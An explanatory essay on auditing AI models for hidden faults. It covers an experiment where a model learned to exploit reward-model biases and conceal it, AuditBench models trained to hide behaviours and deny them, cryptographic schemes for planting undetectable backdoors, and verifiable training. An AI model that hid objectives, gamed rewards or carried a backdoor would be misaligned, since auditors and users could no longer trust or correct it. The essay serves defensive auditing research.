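Researchers can test auditors by hiding a fault in a model and asking them to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic taught a model that the programs used to score answers during training had a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know about this objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. The successful teams could study the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

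Gurnee and colleagues later applied their word lists to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lists even when they asked the model an unrelated question such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a version without the hidden objective. The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which words to look for, which an auditor would not.

Auditing a single model with one hidden objective can't show how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per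 investigation, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses an extra model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examine activations did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3% because it led models to report faults they didn't have.

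The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the builders had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. With these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

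These results depend on the agent as well as the tools, so they don't contradict Anthropic's experiment, in which access to the weights helped. In one case, a tool's summaries plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. But the agent also had the advantage of knowing that every model had something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

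With a known success rate, an auditor can at least work out how much a failed search is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit would find it 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%. (This assumes that auditors never report a fault that isn't there, which the benchmark didn't measure.)

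### Backdoors that an examiner cannot find

Better tools should improve these success rates, but they can't overcome some limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank finding out. The paper proves two results about when this is possible.

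One result covers any classifier, but it assumes that the examiner can only send queries. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given document but that anyone can check. The company adds a component that reads the last digits of an application as a signature on the rest of it, and reverses the decision if the signature is valid. An examiner without the key could find a valid signature only by luck. If that takes 2^128 attempts, a computer that makes a billion a second would need about 10^22 years. The examiner therefore can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The result doesn't rule out that someone who could read the weights would notice the extra component.

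The other result covers examiners who have all the weights and the training data, but only for a much narrower group of models. In these models, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the final step learns from the data. The company uses the correct training method and data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones could also be used to solve certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve efficiently. Nobody has proved that the problems are that hard, but much ordinary encryption relies on similar assumptions.

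The theorem limits formal verification. Suppose that a training method normally produces networks that small changes to the input can't fool, and that somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor of this type in them. A sound verifier will never certify a network with the backdoor, because small changes do fool it. If the verifier could quickly certify most networks without the backdoor, it would reveal which networks had one, and the theorem rules out any efficient method of doing that. So an efficient verifier must usually fail to certify the networks without the backdoor too.

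The 2022 proof for examiners with full access doesn't cover modern language models, whose layers all change during training, and theorists have since tried to extend it. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 paper covers a class of neural networks and language models but needs a much stronger cryptographic assumption. The 2026 paper studies statistical rather than computational undetectability for examiners who can see the weights.

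These theorems show that somebody could build such a backdoor, not that anybody has put one in a real product. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these differ in kind from cryptographic backdoors. According to the 2022 paper, backdoors made by poisoning would also probably be detectable. An auditor who looks for poisoned data may therefore catch backdoors planted by ordinary criminals but be unable to detect one planted by a developer with expert cryptographers.

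The owner may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works if the owner knows how large a change to the input the backdoor needs, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. Training the model a little further may also fail, because the backdoors based on signatures can survive it. *Oblivious defense in ML models*, which Goldwasser published with other colleagues in 2025, is about removing backdoors without detecting them.

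### How the model was made

An auditor who can't rule out a backdoor by examining the finished model can instead check how the developer made it. The simplest evidence is a record of the training data, with a hash of each file so that the auditor can detect whether anyone replaces it later. Such a record can show that a file was in the collection, but not that the developer used nothing else.

An auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights, provided both runs round their sums the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the rounding problem. A full repeat takes as much computation as the original, so the auditor might divide the training into 1,000 stages and repeat 30 at random. The auditor would then have about a 96% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 100 stages, but only a 3% chance if the developer cheated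 in one. A developer can plant the hidden pattern in the 2022 theorem by cheating only in the choice of random numbers at the start, so the auditor should always check that step.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the developer keep the data and weights secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says this is much harder than proving a single answer, because training is far longer, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before. It describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data and weights, such as how many training documents mention a certain supplier, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct.

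These proofs have so far worked only for small models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that a system called zkDL can prove one training update in under a second for a network with 10 million weights, using 64 examples at a time. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one update for a model with 405 billion weights could take about 11 hours. Training a large language model takes many thousands of updates, usually with much larger batches. Two papers from autumn 2026 address this problem. The subtitle of *Training Witnesses* (2026) gives its aim as "Trusting the Training without Trusting the Trainer", and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof for language models.

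In *zkLLMPoT*, an accepted proof convinces the auditor only that a stated measure, such as the model's average error, has the value the developer claims for the committed weights and the given texts. It doesn't show that the texts were harmless. If a fraud detector learned from invoices that a corrupt manager had approved, the developer could still produce a valid proof that it had trained the detector on them.

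The proof must also cover the random numbers, or the developer could still hide a pattern in them. The developer and the buyer could choose the starting seed together. The developer publishes a hash of a secret number, the buyer announces its own number, and the developer then reveals the secret. They combine the two numbers into the seed, so neither can control the result. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such schemes suit a buyer who only rents computing power and specifies everything else. If the buyer also relies on the developer to choose the data and the training method, which is the usual reason for buying a model, a proof that the developer followed its own plan gives much less assurance.

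### What a full audit would require

Nobody can currently meet the standard in the table's middle column for a large language model's behaviour or reasons. The last column lists claims that an auditor of the payment agent could reasonably sign.

| What the auditor examines | What a full answer would need | A claim within reach |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | A record of every action by every route | The log matches the bank's statement for the year, and every order passed the rules in force |
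| How it behaves | A result for every possible input | We found no wrong payments in 10,000 invoices drawn at random from last year's |
| Why it behaves that way | An explanation that leaves out nothing that could change an output | Our methods found 58% of the planted faults in similar models, and they found none in this one |
| How it was made | Proof of every training step and random choice, and evidence that the data was sound | The weights in use match the developer's published hash, and we have seen its list of data sources |

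Even a perfect answer in one row wouldn't make up for a gap in another. An auditor can't tell from a complete training record how the model will treat an unusual invoice, or from an explanation of its weights whether somebody bypassed the rule layer last March.

The weaker claims are more useful when combined with a limit that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the auditor finds no wrong payments in 10,000 tests, and the firm has proved that its gate never sends more than 10,000 without two signatures. If next year's 200,000 invoices resemble the tested ones and none has a second signature, the firm can expect to lose at most about 600,000 (60 wrong payments of 10,000 each). If a thief finds a type of invoice that nobody tested, the estimate no longer applies, but the ceiling of 50,000 a day still does. A firm that checks its payments against genuine orders every evening could then stop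 the agent after one day's losses.

A general-purpose chatbot has no such limit, so its auditor must rely much more on the claims about behaviour and reasons, where the evidence is weakest.
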